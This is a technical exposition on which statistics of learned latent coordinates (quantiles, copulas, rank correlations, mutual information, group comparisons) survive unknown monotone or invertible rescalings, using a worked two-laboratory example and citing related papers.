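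Authors often state the first rule for every increasing map, but *Quantiles symmetry* (2010) points out that it can fail if h jumps. For example, let z be uniform between 0 and 1, and let h leave values below ½ unchanged and add 1 to the rest. The median of z is ½ and h(½) is 1.5, but the median of h(z) is ½.

Quantiles found by interpolating between cases generally do not carry over when the coordinate is transformed, just as a median found by averaging the two middle values does not. Stevens called interpolation "wholly out of bounds" on an ordinal scale. An analyst can avoid it by always using the value of an actual case.

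### Settling the direction

One labelled pair determines the direction of the whole coordinate. If an expert knows that case a has more of the factor than case b, but ẑ(a) < ẑ(b), multiplying the coordinate by −1 puts every case in the right order.

The two cases should be far apart in rank, because errors in a fitted coordinate can swap close neighbours. A wrong label reverses the whole ranking, so a few more pairs are worth labelling. If each label is independently right 90% of the time, the majority of three labels is right about 97% of the time.

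One pair is enough only if the factor's range has no gaps. If the range has one gap and the theorem allows a separate map on each side, the analyst needs three pairs. A pair within each part shows the direction of that part's map, and a pair across the gap shows which part is higher.

Without any labels, an analyst can still tell whether case b lies between a and c, whether two cases lie on the same side of the median, and whether a case is among the most extreme 5%, counting both ends. If a patient's coordinate changes on Monday and again on Tuesday, both laboratories will agree on whether the two changes went in the same direction, although neither knows whether the factor rose or fell on either day.

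### Units, zero points and equal steps

A monotone map can stretch the scale, so the coordinate has no unit. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in A and about 54 in B. The map can also move the zero point. The median case has a value of 0 in A, but all values are positive in B. So neither a value of 0 nor a positive value shows whether the factor is absent or present.

Equal steps on the coordinate are not necessarily equal amounts of the factor either. Three cases at 0, 1 and 2 in A are at 1, 7.4 and 54.6 in B. The two gaps are equal in A, but in B the second is more than seven times the first.

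Midpoints have the same problem. A case at z₁ = 0.3 is above the midpoint of the cases at −1 and 1 for A but below it for B, because B's midpoint corresponds to z₁ ≈ 0.66. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009) gives the general result that comparing two arithmetic means is meaningless on an ordinal scale.

### Skewness, peaks and density

The shape of a coordinate's histogram depends on how h spaces out the cases. If h is smooth, the density changes according to

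p_ẑ(h(z)) = p_z(z) / |h′(z)|.

The density falls where h spreads cases apart and rises where h squeezes them together, so skewness describes a laboratory's scale and not the factor. A's first coordinate is normal and has a skewness of 0, while B's first coordinate has a skewness of about 414. B's second coordinate has a skewness of about −414 because of the reversal.

The "most typical" case, where the density peaks, also changes. It is the median case in A and the case at the 2nd percentile in B. The density in B at the case with factor value z₁ is proportional to exp(−z₁²/2 − 2z₁), which is largest at z₁ = −2.

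An invertible map can even change the number of peaks in a distribution. *In search of noise-induced bimodality* (Kim and Sauro, 2012) discusses an experiment in which cells exposed to a growth factor seemed to fall into two groups, with low and high activity of a signalling protein. Biologists usually plot such fluorescence data on a logarithmic scale. Kim and Sauro simulated cells and found distributions with one peak, or barely two, on a linear scale and two clear peaks on a logarithmic one. The logarithm compresses large values, which packs the cells at the high end closer together. In the original data, the two peaks remained on a linear scale at two doses but not at the lowest one. A learned coordinate has no such linear scale to check against, so two peaks on it are no evidence of two kinds of case.

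Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how little the density constrains. If h is the cumulative distribution function of z, which replaces each value by its quantile, then h′ = p_z and the new density is 1 everywhere. Any continuous distribution can thus become uniform, with no peaks at all. Their Proposition 1 goes further. Choose any continuous score s(z) that stays above some positive number, and let

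h(z) = ∫₀ᶻ p_z(t)/s(t) dt.

If an increasing map h has derivative h′ = p_z/s, then the density at h(z) is p_z(z)/h′(z) = s(z). An increasing map can therefore give each case almost any density.

A continuous increasing h on the whole line preserves a gap in the range but can remove a dip in the density. If no cases lie between 1 and 2, none lie between h(1) and h(2), so the gap may widen or narrow but cannot close. A dip contains some cases, and h can squeeze them together until they are as dense as their neighbours. This distinction is hard to use in practice because every finite sample has empty spaces between its values, and a deep dip can look just like a gap. A smooth map with non-zero slope also preserves sudden jumps in the density, which can serve as landmarks (see "Extra information that makes distances and magnitudes readable").

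### Differential entropy

The *differential entropy* of a continuous variable, H(z) = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz, is meant to measure how spread out or unpredictable it is. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, already warned that it is relative to the coordinate system. For one coordinate, the change-of-variable formula is

H(h(z)) = H(z) + E[log |h′(z)|].

A's first coordinate has an entropy of ½·ln(2πe) ≈ 1.42 nats. For B, h′(z) = 2·exp(2z), so the extra term is ln 2 + 2·E[z₁] = ln 2, and the entropy is about 2.11 nats. Converting the coordinate to quantiles makes the entropy 0. Multiplying the coordinate by a small enough positive number makes the entropy as negative as we like.

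Shannon adds that the differences of entropies used in communication theory do not depend on the coordinates, because both terms change by the same amount. This is true of the difference between a variable's entropy before and after learning something else, averaged over the same cases, which is why mutual information is readable (see "Measuring dependence between coordinates"). It isn't true of the difference between two populations' entropies. If z₁ is normal with the same variance in both populations, but has mean 0 in the first and mean 1 in the second, A finds equal entropies while B finds that the second population's entropy is 2 nats higher, because the average of ln|h′(z₁)| = ln 2 + 2z₁ is 2 higher there.

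### Anomaly detection by density

A common way to look for unusual cases is to fit a density and flag the cases where it is low. Le Lan and Dinh argue that this method would be unreliable even with perfect density estimates, because the density depends on how the data are represented, and whether a case is anomalous should not. Earlier studies had found that image models trained on one standard dataset failed to flag pictures from a completely different one, and many researchers had blamed inaccurate density estimates.

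The two laboratories show how serious this is for a single coordinate. Each has the correct density for its own first coordinate and flags the 5% of cases where that density is lowest. A flags everything more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, half at each end. B's density, as a function of z₁, is symmetric around −2, so B flags almost only the cases above z₁ = 1.645, the top 5%. Only about 3 in 100,000 cases fall below z₁ = −4, yet a case at that value has the same density in B as the median case.

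Le Lan and Dinh stress that the problem persists even when the representation contains only relevant information and each axis matches a meaningful variable. Identifying the factors better therefore doesn't solve it as long as their scale is unknown. Density may sometimes be the right criterion, for instance if an engineer has reason to care about cases per volt. Le Lan and Dinh allow for this, but they want the engineer to state the reason. There is usually no such reason for a learned coordinate, because nobody chose its scale.

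One recommended alternative is a *density ratio*, p(z)/q(z), where q describes some background population. Replacing z with h(z) divides both densities by |h′(z)|, so their ratio stays the same. The analyst has to choose q, which amounts to an explicit guess about where anomalies come from.

Flagging the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% by rank also gives the same cases in both laboratories, even if their scales run in opposite directions. But this flags 5% of every dataset, including a healthy one. It also can't find rare cases in the middle of the range, because the ranks in a single sample contain no information about whether the middle is crowded or sparse.

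### Adding a step and decoding the result

To find out what a coordinate represents, researchers often change it for one case, keep the other coordinates fixed, and decode the result into a picture. A series of such changes is called a *traversal*. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that for most models the outcome of adding a fixed step to a coordinate is not determined.

Their argument is short when only one coordinate changes. Laboratory A starts at z, adds δ and decodes f(z + δ). A second laboratory uses the coordinate h(z), adds the same δ and decodes with f∘h⁻¹, which gives f(h⁻¹(h(z) + δ)). Because f is invertible, the pictures agree only if

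h(z + δ) = h(z) + δ.

In other words, h must *commute* with the shift, so that stepping and then changing the scale gives the same result as changing the scale and then stepping. If this holds for every z and δ, setting z = 0 gives h(δ) = h(0) + δ, so h only adds a constant. Even a rescaling such as h(z) = 2z fails. Commuting with a single step size is not enough to show that h only adds a constant. For example, h(z) = z + 0.1·sin(2πz) is increasing and commutes with a step of 1, but not with a step of ½.

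In the example, suppose both laboratories start from a case at the median of the first factor and add 1 to their own value for that factor. A's value goes from 0 to 1, the 84th percentile of z₁. B's value goes from 1 to 2, which corresponds to z₁ = ½·ln 2 ≈ 0.35, only about the 64th percentile. If they subtract 1 instead, A's value reaches the 16th percentile, but B's reaches 0, a value that no case has and that B's decoder cannot accept.

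The size of the change also depends on the starting point. B's step of 1 moves z₁ from −2 almost exactly to the median, but from 2 only to 2.01. In B's pictures, the factor might therefore appear to have dramatic effects at the low end and hardly any at the high end, entirely because of B's scale.

Some papers scale their steps to the spread of the coordinates. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) abandoned the usual range of −3 to 3 because some coordinates had a much smaller spread, and used 1.5 times the lowest and highest values in a batch of 128 images. *Efficient Flow Matching using Latent Variables* (2025) moved coordinates of handwritten digits up to five standard deviations either side of their encoded mean. Such ranges can compensate for a linear change of scale but not for a nonlinear one. If each of our laboratories steps up from the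 median by one standard deviation of its own coordinate, A again reaches the 84th percentile, while B reaches the 98th.

Traversing the whole range is safer. *Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models* (2026) confines each coordinate to the interval from 0 to 1, so a traversal can cover every value. The pictures mostly changed smoothly, with abrupt changes at what seemed to be boundaries between classes. Under a monotone map, a full traversal from the same case shows the same pictures in the same or reverse order, so we can interpret the fact that one kind of picture comes between two others. We can't interpret how fast the pictures change, because another monotone map could spread an abrupt change over half the range.

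Stating the step in quantiles solves the problem. If both laboratories move the case from the 50th to the 84th percentile, A sets its coordinate to 1, B sets its coordinate to e² ≈ 7.39, and both decode the same picture. If they don't know whether their coordinates increase in the same direction, both can decode the quantiles p and 1 − p. They will get the same two pictures, though perhaps with the labels swapped.

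Equal quantile steps still don't change the factor by equal amounts. If A's scale is the true one, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile adds 0.25 to z₁, and moving from the 85th to the 95th adds 0.61. A shift can also produce a rare combination of coordinates. The two factors have a correlation of 0.8, so among cases with z₂ = −1, z₁ has mean −0.8 and standard deviation 0.6. Raising z₁ to 1 for such a case puts it three standard deviations above that mean. A real decoder has been trained on almost no data of this kind, and two fitted decoders may disagree about the picture even if the theorem applies. Using quantiles of z₁ among cases with similar z₂ avoids this, and these quantiles don't depend on the scale either.

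### Quantiles need a reference population

A quantile describes a case's position in a particular population, so it can change even if the case stays the same. Suppose a patient has z₁ = 1 in a clinic where z₁ is standard normal, which puts the patient at the 84th percentile. A year later the clinic admits more severe cases, and the mean of z₁ has risen to 1. The patient still has z₁ = 1 but is now at the 50th percentile, and so appears to have improved. Decoding the 84th percentile now also means decoding z₁ = 2 instead of z₁ = 1.

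Computing quantiles separately in each population also hides any difference between the populations, since both will have a uniform distribution with a median of 0.5. The same problem arises in genetics with *quantile normalization*, which forces the measurements from different samples to have the same distribution. In a simulation in *Evaluation of Bias-Variance Trade-Off for Commonly Used Post-Summarizing Normalization Procedures*, genes with a true difference of 1.8 between two groups had an average difference of 1.80 before normalization and 0.99 after it. *Strategies for analyzing highly enriched IP-chip datasets* reports that normalizing data from normal and mutant yeast together removed virtually all of the biological differences, so the study normalized only repeats of the same experiment together. A test called *quantro* can be run before normalization to check whether distributions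 differ more between groups than within them.

For a learned coordinate, the remedy is to choose one reference sample, keep it fixed, and report every case's position in that sample. This works because the share of the sample at or below a new value v stays the same when a strictly increasing map is applied to both the sample and v, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states. The new case doesn't have to belong to the reference population. In the clinic, the patient would stay at the 84th percentile of the original patients, and the median of the new population would also be at that percentile, which shows that the population has shifted (comparisons of whole distributions are covered in "Comparing groups and environments on a coordinate"). The same fitted model must score both populations, and the reference sample must be broad enough, because every case above its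 highest value gets the same percentile.

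## Measuring dependence between coordinates

Within a single population, a coordinate's quantiles are always uniform, so we can't use them to learn how its factor is distributed. But we can use the quantiles of two coordinates to learn how their factors are related. If patients with a high value of one factor usually have a high value of another, the two coordinates' quantiles tend to rise together, however much a laboratory has stretched its scales. The joint distribution of the quantiles is called the *copula*. When the unknown maps are monotone, it contains everything we can learn about dependence.

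### Copulas and Sklar's theorem

Let F₁ and F₂ be the cumulative distribution functions of two continuous factors, so that F₁(z₁) is a case's quantile on the first factor. The copula is

C(u₁, u₂) = P(F₁(z₁) ≤ u₁, F₂(z₂) ≤ u₂).

For example, C(½, ½) is the share of cases below both medians. It is 25% if the factors are independent and about 40% for Laboratory A's factors, which have a correlation of 0.8.

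The mathematician Abe Sklar showed in 1959 that every joint distribution has the form

F(z₁, …, zₙ) = C(F₁(z₁), …, Fₙ(zₙ))

for some copula C. Conversely, any copula combined with any n single-variable distributions gives a valid joint distribution. If all the variables are continuous, only one copula fits. A joint distribution then splits cleanly into the separate distributions, which a monotone map can change almost at will, and the copula, which describes how the variables go together.

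The clean split fails for factors that take only a few values. Many copulas then fit the same data, and measures such as Kendall's rank correlation depend on how common each value is. *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)* (Geenens, 2023) argues that users of the theorem tend to overlook this failure. Suppose two yes-or-no factors always agree. The simplest version of Kendall's coefficient is 0.5 if half the cases are "yes", but only 0.18 if a tenth are. Laboratories A and B would still get the same coefficient, because relabelling the values doesn't change how common they are. But a difference in the coefficient between two hospitals might only mean that "yes" is rarer in one of them.

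### What a monotone map does to the copula

An increasing map doesn't change any case's quantile, so it preserves the pairs of quantiles and therefore the copula. *Copula Variational Bayes inference via information geometry* (2018) calls this the copula's rank-invariant property.

A decreasing map replaces each quantile u with 1 − u. If only the second coordinate is reversed, the new copula is

P(U₁ ≤ u₁, 1 − U₂ ≤ u₂) = u₁ − C(u₁, 1 − u₂),

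where U₁ and U₂ are the original quantiles. This flips the unit square upside down. Reversing both coordinates gives u₁ + u₂ − 1 + C(1 − u₁, 1 − u₂), which *W-transforms* (2025) lists along with the other reflections. In the example, Laboratory B's second coordinate runs backwards, so the share of its cases below both medians is ½ − C(½, ½), or about 10% instead of 40%.

Each of the n coordinates can be reversed or not, so the data determine the copula up to at most 2ⁿ mirror images. If the theorem allows invertible maps that are not monotone, the data determine much less about the copula. For example, two identical factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 have a Spearman correlation of 1. Applying the earlier map, which reverses only the upper half of the interval, to one of them lowers the correlation to 0.75, although each factor still determines the other exactly.

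### Rank correlations

*Spearman's coefficient* is the ordinary correlation of the two sets of quantiles. A uniform variable has mean ½ and variance 1/12, which gives

ρ_S = 12·E[U₁U₂] − 3.

Reversing the second coordinate turns this into

12·E[U₁(1 − U₂)] − 3 = 6 − 12·E[U₁U₂] − 3 = −ρ_S.

*Kendall's τ* is the probability that two cases drawn at random are *concordant* minus the probability that they are *discordant*. They are concordant if the case that is higher on one coordinate is also higher on the other, and discordant if it is lower. Reversing one coordinate makes every concordant pair discordant and every discordant pair concordant, so τ also keeps its size and changes its sign. Reversing both coordinates changes neither coefficient.

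For normal factors with correlation ρ, Spearman's coefficient is (6/π)·arcsin(ρ/2) and Kendall's is (2/π)·arcsin(ρ). Laboratory A therefore finds 0.79 and 0.59, and Laboratory B finds −0.79 and −0.59. Both can report that the first two factors are strongly related, but neither can report that they rise together without knowing whether its two coordinates have the same direction relative to the factors.

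If a clinician already knows that two factors increase together, a negative rank correlation between their coordinates also shows that exactly one coordinate is reversed. One pair of cases labelled for either factor is then enough to determine the direction of both coordinates.

### Three coordinates and the signs that survive

With three coordinates, some information about signs survives every reversal. Let sᵢ be −1 if coordinate i is reversed and +1 if it is not. Each rank correlation rᵢⱼ becomes sᵢsⱼrᵢⱼ, so the product of all three becomes

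(s₁s₂r₁₂)(s₁s₃r₁₃)(s₂s₃r₂₃) = s₁²s₂²s₃²·r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃ = r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃.

If the product of the three correlations is positive, we can choose directions for the coordinates so that all three factors rise together. If it is negative, at least one pair will move in opposite directions whatever directions we choose. For example, correlations of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.3 might describe two factors that both rise with a third but partly trade off against each other. Another laboratory could report 0.5, −0.5 and 0.3 for the same factors, but could not report three positive correlations.

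Ten coordinates have 45 pairwise correlations. If none is zero, choosing the directions of nine coordinates relative to the tenth arbitrarily sets the signs of their correlations with it. The data then determine the other 36 signs.

### Tail dependence

Two factors may be nearly unrelated in ordinary cases but extreme together, as when two organs fail in the same severe illness. The coefficient of *upper tail dependence* is the limit of

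P(U₂ > q | U₁ > q)

as q approaches 1. *Lower tail dependence* is the corresponding limit at the bottom of both scales. Both depend only on the copula, so increasing maps leave them unchanged.

Reversing a coordinate moves the dependence to another corner of the unit square. If the factors tend to be high together and the second coordinate is reversed, the extreme cases have high values on the first coordinate and low values on the second, so the standard upper tail coefficient would miss them. If both coordinates are reversed, upper tail dependence appears as lower tail dependence. An analyst who doesn't know the directions should therefore compute the coefficient at all four corners. The four coefficients show whether extremes coincide, but not whether they coincide among the sickest patients or the healthiest.

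The limit can also differ greatly from the value at an ordinary threshold. In Laboratory A, about 56% of the cases in the top tenth on the first factor are also in the top tenth on the second. For the top hundredth, the share is about 37%, and for a normal copula with a correlation below 1 it approaches zero as the threshold rises. The 56% and 37% can be read from the coordinates just as the limit can, and they are much easier to estimate. Laboratory B gets the same percentages if it compares the top of its first coordinate with the bottom of its second.

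### Mutual information

Rank correlations measure how consistently two factors rise or fall together, and can be zero for factors that are closely related in another way. *Mutual information* measures any kind of dependence. For two factors with a joint density, it is

I(z₁; z₂) = E[ln( p(z₁, z₂) / (p₁(z₁)·p₂(z₂)) )].

The fraction is how often a combination of values occurs, divided by how often it would occur if the factors were independent. Mutual information is zero exactly when the factors are independent.

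Applying a smooth invertible map to each coordinate doesn't change the mutual information between them. The maps divide both the joint density and the product of the separate densities by |h₁′(z₁)|·|h₂′(z₂)|, so the ratio of the two stays the same for every case. Mutual information is the average of that ratio's logarithm, so it stays the same too. The density ratio used to find anomalies is unchanged for the same reason.

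This also means that the fraction itself can be read. If a case is one standard deviation above the mean on both of A's factors, its combination of values occurs about 2.6 times as often as it would under independence. If the case is one standard deviation above on the first factor and one below on the second, its combination occurs about 0.03 times as often. Laboratory B would compute the same two numbers for the same two cases. Two laboratories can therefore agree on whether a combination is unusual, but not on whether a case has low density.

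The result doesn't depend on smoothness. Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, prove it for all continuous one-to-one maps, using a definition without densities. Cut the range of each variable into finitely many pieces, E₁, E₂, … and G₁, G₂, …, and compute

Σ P(Eᵢ × Gⱼ)·ln[ P(Eᵢ × Gⱼ) / (P(Eᵢ)·P(Gⱼ)) ].

Mutual information is the least upper bound of this sum over all ways of cutting the variables' values into pieces. A one-to-one map h sends the piece Eᵢ to h(Eᵢ), which contains the same cases, so every sum that could be obtained before the map can still be obtained after it, and mutual information cannot fall. Since transforming one variable never adds information about another, mutual information stays the same.

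Mutual information is also a property of the copula alone. If we use the quantiles as coordinates, the separate densities both equal 1, and only the copula's density c remains:

I(z₁; z₂) = ∫∫ c(u₁, u₂)·ln c(u₁, u₂) du₁ du₂.

The right-hand side is minus the copula's differential entropy, which is the main result of *Mutual information is copula entropy* (Ma and Sun, 2008). The joint entropy is therefore the sum of the separate entropies minus the mutual information. Laboratory A's joint entropy is 2.33 nats and Laboratory B's is 3.71, because their scales differ. The separate entropies add up to 2.84 nats for A and 4.22 for B, so the mutual information is 0.51 nats in both.

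For jointly normal factors, the formula −½·ln(1 − ρ²) gives the same 0.51 nats. *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2024) shows that for other pairs of coordinates, the formula gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, even after each coordinate is converted to a normal scale, because two variables can each be normal without being jointly normal. In the paper's example, one variable is standard normal and a coin flip decides whether the other equals it or its negative. The correlation is zero, so the formula gives zero, but the true mutual information is infinite because either variable determines the other's absolute value exactly. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are also zero.

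### Maximal correlation and Rényi's axioms

In 1959 the mathematician Alfréd Rényi proposed seven conditions for a general measure of dependence, which *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) sets out. The measure should

- be defined for any two variables that are not constant
- be symmetric
- lie between 0 and 1
- be 0 exactly when the variables are independent
- stay the same under one-to-one maps of each variable
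- be 1 if either variable is a function of the other
- equal |ρ| for jointly normal variables.

The fifth condition is the invariance needed for learned coordinates. Rényi showed that the *maximal correlation*, introduced by Gebelein in 1941, meets all seven conditions. It is the highest Pearson correlation between f(z₁) and g(z₂) over all functions f and g with finite variance. Because the maximum covers every possible rescaling of each coordinate, the unknown scales don't affect it.

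*On Nonsymmetric Nonparametric Measures of Dependence* (2015) objects that maximal correlation is hard to calculate and equals 1 too often. For example, suppose two symmetric factors always have the same sign but are otherwise unrelated. Taking f and g to be the sign gives a correlation of 1, although knowing one factor reveals only the sign of the other. Their mutual information, ln 2 or 0.69 nats, describes this limited dependence better.

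Rényi's condition of invariance under all one-to-one maps is also stronger than some theorems require. According to *Copula Correlation* (2013), Schweizer and Wolff proposed weaker axioms for continuous variables in 1981, and several measures computed from the copula satisfy them. These measures suit coordinates known up to a monotone map. If the theorem allows any invertible map, the measure must satisfy Rényi's original condition, as mutual information does.

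### Why the Pearson correlation fails

The Pearson correlation compares distances from the mean, so it depends on the scale. For Laboratory B, the moments of a normal variable's exponential give

Corr(exp(2z₁), exp(2z₂)) = (exp(4ρ) − 1) / (exp(4) − 1).

With ρ = 0.8, this is 0.44, and reversing the second coordinate makes it −0.44. The table also shows what the laboratories would find if the true correlation were −0.8.

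| Measure | A, if ρ = 0.8 | B, if ρ = 0.8 | A, if ρ = −0.8 | B, if ρ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | 0.79 | −0.79 | −0.79 | 0.79 |
| Kendall | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.59 | 0.59 |
| Pearson | 0.80 | −0.44 | −0.80 | 0.02 |

The factors here are as strongly related as in the first two columns, although an analyst would normally take a Pearson correlation of 0.02 to mean that two variables are unrelated. The correlation is small because the exponential gives a few very high cases nearly all the weight, and when one factor is very high the other is low, which on B's scale is hardly different from average. Even if z₂ were exactly −z₁, B would find 0.02.

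An increasing map can also change the sign of a Pearson correlation. Suppose three equally common cases have coordinates (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), which have a Pearson correlation of 0.5. Replacing 1, 2 and 3 with 0, 1 and 1.1 on both coordinates preserves their order but changes the correlation to −0.35. This can't happen with jointly normal factors, because their dependence has the same sign at every pair of thresholds, but other factors may not have this property.

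Koike, Lin and Wang (2023), in *Invariant correlation under marginal transforms*, determine exactly when applying the same function to two variables never changes their Pearson correlation. For two continuous variables that play symmetric roles, this happens when the two values are identical with some probability r and independent otherwise. The correlation is then always r. If the variables have different distributions, the constant correlation can only be zero, unless both variables take just two values. Allowing only increasing functions adds few cases.

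The problem is worse for learned coordinates because each one has its own map. Suppose an increasing map squeezes the bottom 99% of cases on the first coordinate close to 0 and the top 1% close to 1, while another squeezes the lower half of the second coordinate close to 0 and the upper half close to 1. The Pearson correlation can then hardly exceed 0.10, even if the two factors are identical. Making the top group smaller brings the correlation as close to zero as we like. So for continuous factors, all equally good fits have the same Pearson correlation if and only if the factors are independent. The same problem affects scores that correlate a coordinate with a known factor (see "Checking a learned coordinate against the truth or a second model").

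### Coordinates that are independent by assumption

Many theorems in nonlinear ICA assume that the factors are independent within each environment. The copula is then the product u₁·u₂·…·uₙ, whose density is 1 everywhere (Ma and Sun, 2007, *Copula Component Analysis*). Every rank correlation and every mutual information between the factors is therefore zero within an environment, so measuring them gives no new information about the factors. If the fitted coordinates are dependent there, either the assumption is wrong or the model hasn't fully separated the factors. For example, a coordinate equal to z₁ + 0.2·z₂ has a correlation of about 0.2 with z₂ even if the two factors are independent and have equal variance.

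Pooling environments can create dependence that has little to do with how the factors relate to each other. Suppose two factors are independent and normal with variance 1 in each of two hospitals, but both have mean 0 in the first and mean 2 in the second. If each hospital supplies half the cases, the Spearman correlation across all cases is 0.53. Both laboratories will find this correlation, up to sign, but it arises only because both factors are higher on average in the second hospital.

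The informative quantity here is the dependence between a coordinate and the auxiliary variable. In the example, each factor carries 0.34 nats of information about which hospital a case came from, out of a possible 0.69. We could also measure a coordinate's dependence on an outcome, such as relapse or blood pressure. The outcome's scale is known, so only the coordinate's map is unknown, and that map does not change the mutual information. A laboratory can therefore report that one factor is more informative about relapse than another. It can also report the size of a factor's rank correlation with blood pressure, and the sign if the coordinate's direction is known.

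In causal representation learning, the factors can depend on one another within an environment, so the copula between coordinates is worth studying. Whether a dependence disappears when a third factor is held fixed is a question about causal structure (see "Reading causal structure and causal effects").

### Estimating mutual information from a sample

Elementwise invertible maps don't change the mutual information between coordinates, but they can change most estimates of it. A histogram estimator, for example, divides each coordinate into bins of equal width, counts the cases in each cell, and applies the formula to the counts. With ten bins and 10,000 cases, over 99% of Laboratory B's values for the first coordinate typically fall into a single bin, because a few huge values stretch the range. The binned coordinate then barely varies, so the estimate is far lower than for Laboratory A.

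The most popular alternative is the KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each case, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour using both coordinates together. It then counts how many cases lie within that distance on each coordinate separately. If the coordinates are strongly dependent, cases that are close on one tend to be close on the other, so these counts are small and the estimate is high. The method has no fixed bins, but it still uses distances, so stretching a coordinate changes which cases are neighbours.

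To measure such effects, Czyż and colleagues built a benchmark of forty tasks. They started from normal and Student distributions with known mutual information and applied one-to-one maps that leave that value unchanged. They compared nine estimators: four based on neural networks, a nearest-neighbour method (KSG), a kernel method, two methods from a transfer-entropy package (one based on histograms), and one that assumes the data are jointly normal.

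Their section 4.3 tests invariance with a spiral. The variable X has two standard normal components, and the first has a correlation of 0.8 with another variable, Y. The spiral rotates each point of X by an angle that grows with its squared distance from the centre. This leaves the true mutual information at 0.51 nats, but with 10,000 cases the estimates generally got worse as the spiral became tighter. Estimates from the method that assumes normality worsened most.

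The spiral blends the two components of X, so it is not an elementwise map and is most relevant to theorems that recover only a block of factors. Another experiment in the benchmark is closer to an unknown monotone scale. Czyż and colleagues applied x ↦ sign(x)·|x|ᵏ to each dimension separately, which stretches both ends of the scale when k is above 1. The normality-based, KSG and neural estimators were almost perfect for k close to 1 and became less accurate as k increased. Czyż and colleagues warn researchers in nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning that a measure should be robust in practice as well as invariant in theory.

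In the same benchmark, however, 10,000 cases were enough to reliably solve most problems with a single pair of coordinates, where X and Y are each one-dimensional. The largest errors came from high dimensions, sparse dependence, long tails and severe distortions. But Laboratory B's exponential produces a very long tail, and nobody can tell from the data alone whether a fitted model has introduced one.

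### Newer estimators

More recent methods reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. *MIST* (2025) trains a neural network to predict mutual information directly from a sample, using many simulated datasets for which the true value is known. The training data include distributions transformed by the invertible maps from the earlier benchmark, so the network can learn to produce similar estimates on different scales. It substantially outperformed existing methods, even on types of distribution absent from its training data.

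*TENDE* (2025) estimates *transfer entropy*, the information one time series provides about the next step of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. Transfer entropy is built from mutual information, so it has the same invariance. TENDE's estimates stayed close to the true values after a map that raises the size of each value to the power 1.5. In one set of tests, competing methods tended to underestimate transfer entropy, and their bias grew with the number of dimensions.

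*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) found that no method was best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour methods performed best in low dimensions and required the least computation, so they are a sensible choice for pairs of learned coordinates. Neural methods were more useful for high-dimensional data.

The same benchmark tests the effect of scale by comparing normal variables with the same variables converted to quantiles, which have the same copula. The true mutual information was 128 nats across 64 dimensions. The estimator MINDE-C recovered about 100 nats from the normal version but only 50 from the uniform one. MINDE-C learns the slope of the log-density at each point, which varies linearly for a normal distribution but changes abruptly at the edges of a uniform one. KSG was much less sensitive to scale. With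 one neighbour, its average error over a range of dimensions and true values was 1.80 nats on the normal data and 1.91 on the uniform data.

### Ranking the data first

Replacing each coordinate's values with their ranks makes any estimate computed from them invariant to increasing maps, so two laboratories whose coordinates differ by such maps get identical answers. Ma and Sun proposed this in a 2008 paper, where they divide each rank by the number of cases and then apply a nearest-neighbour entropy estimator. Reversing a coordinate does not change their estimate either, because the distances between ranks stay the same. Ranking also fixes the ten-bin histogram, since each bin now holds a tenth of the cases.

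Ma and Sun tested their method on samples of 1,000 normal pairs with correlations from 0 to 0.9 and found it competitive with KSG on the original values. But normal data are easy for KSG, so this experiment mainly shows that ranking does little harm when the original scale already suits KSG.

Estimates can be identical and still all be wrong. When Czyż and colleagues reran their benchmark with ranked data, the estimates changed little on most tasks and sometimes got worse. Because ranking changes each coordinate separately, it can't simplify a complicated copula or undo a spiral. MINDE-C's result shows that a uniform scale can even work badly for a particular estimator.

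An analyst can instead convert the ranks to *normal scores* by replacing each rank with the standard normal value at the same quantile. Normal scores are equally invariant. In the benchmark, the conversion improved estimates for Student distributions and helped histogram methods in low dimensions, though it made the normality-based method worse on Student data.

An analyst can also check an estimator's accuracy at the sample size in use by applying it to pairs simulated from a normal copula with the same Spearman correlation as the real coordinates, for which the true mutual information is known. The error on the real data may differ, because their copula may have a different shape. But an estimator that returns 0.3 nats for simulated data with a true value of 0.51 is unlikely to be reliable on the real coordinates, even if both laboratories get the same estimate.

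## Comparing groups and environments on a coordinate

Rank correlations and mutual information describe how factors vary together within one population. Researchers often want to compare populations instead, for example to find out whether treated patients have more of a factor than untreated ones, and they usually do this with a difference in means. An unknown increasing map can change both the size and the sign of that difference, so two laboratories can disagree about which group has the higher mean even if their coordinates run in the same direction.

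Assume for now that one *encoder*, the fitted function from data to coordinates, scored both groups.

### Two groups whose means change places

Suppose a factor z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 in group P, and normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 in group Q. Q has the higher mean. Now suppose a second laboratory's coordinate is exp(z). For a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of exp(z) is exp(μ + σ²/2), so the second laboratory finds

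P: exp(0 + 1.125) ≈ 3.08
Q: exp(0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 2.72.

P now has the higher mean, although every case has kept its rank. With Laboratory B's exp(2z), the means would be 90 for P and 20 for Q. The exponential stretches the top of the scale, where P has more cases. About 2.3% of P's cases have a factor value above 3, compared with 0.6% of Q's.

Comparisons that use only order do not have this problem. Q's median is higher on both scales (0.5 against 0, and 1.65 against 1). A random member of Q exceeds a random member of P with probability

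Φ(0.5 / √(1.5² + 1²)) ≈ 0.61,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is also 0.61 on the exponential scale, because it depends only on which of the two members is higher. On a reversed coordinate it becomes 0.39, and Q's median is the lower one.

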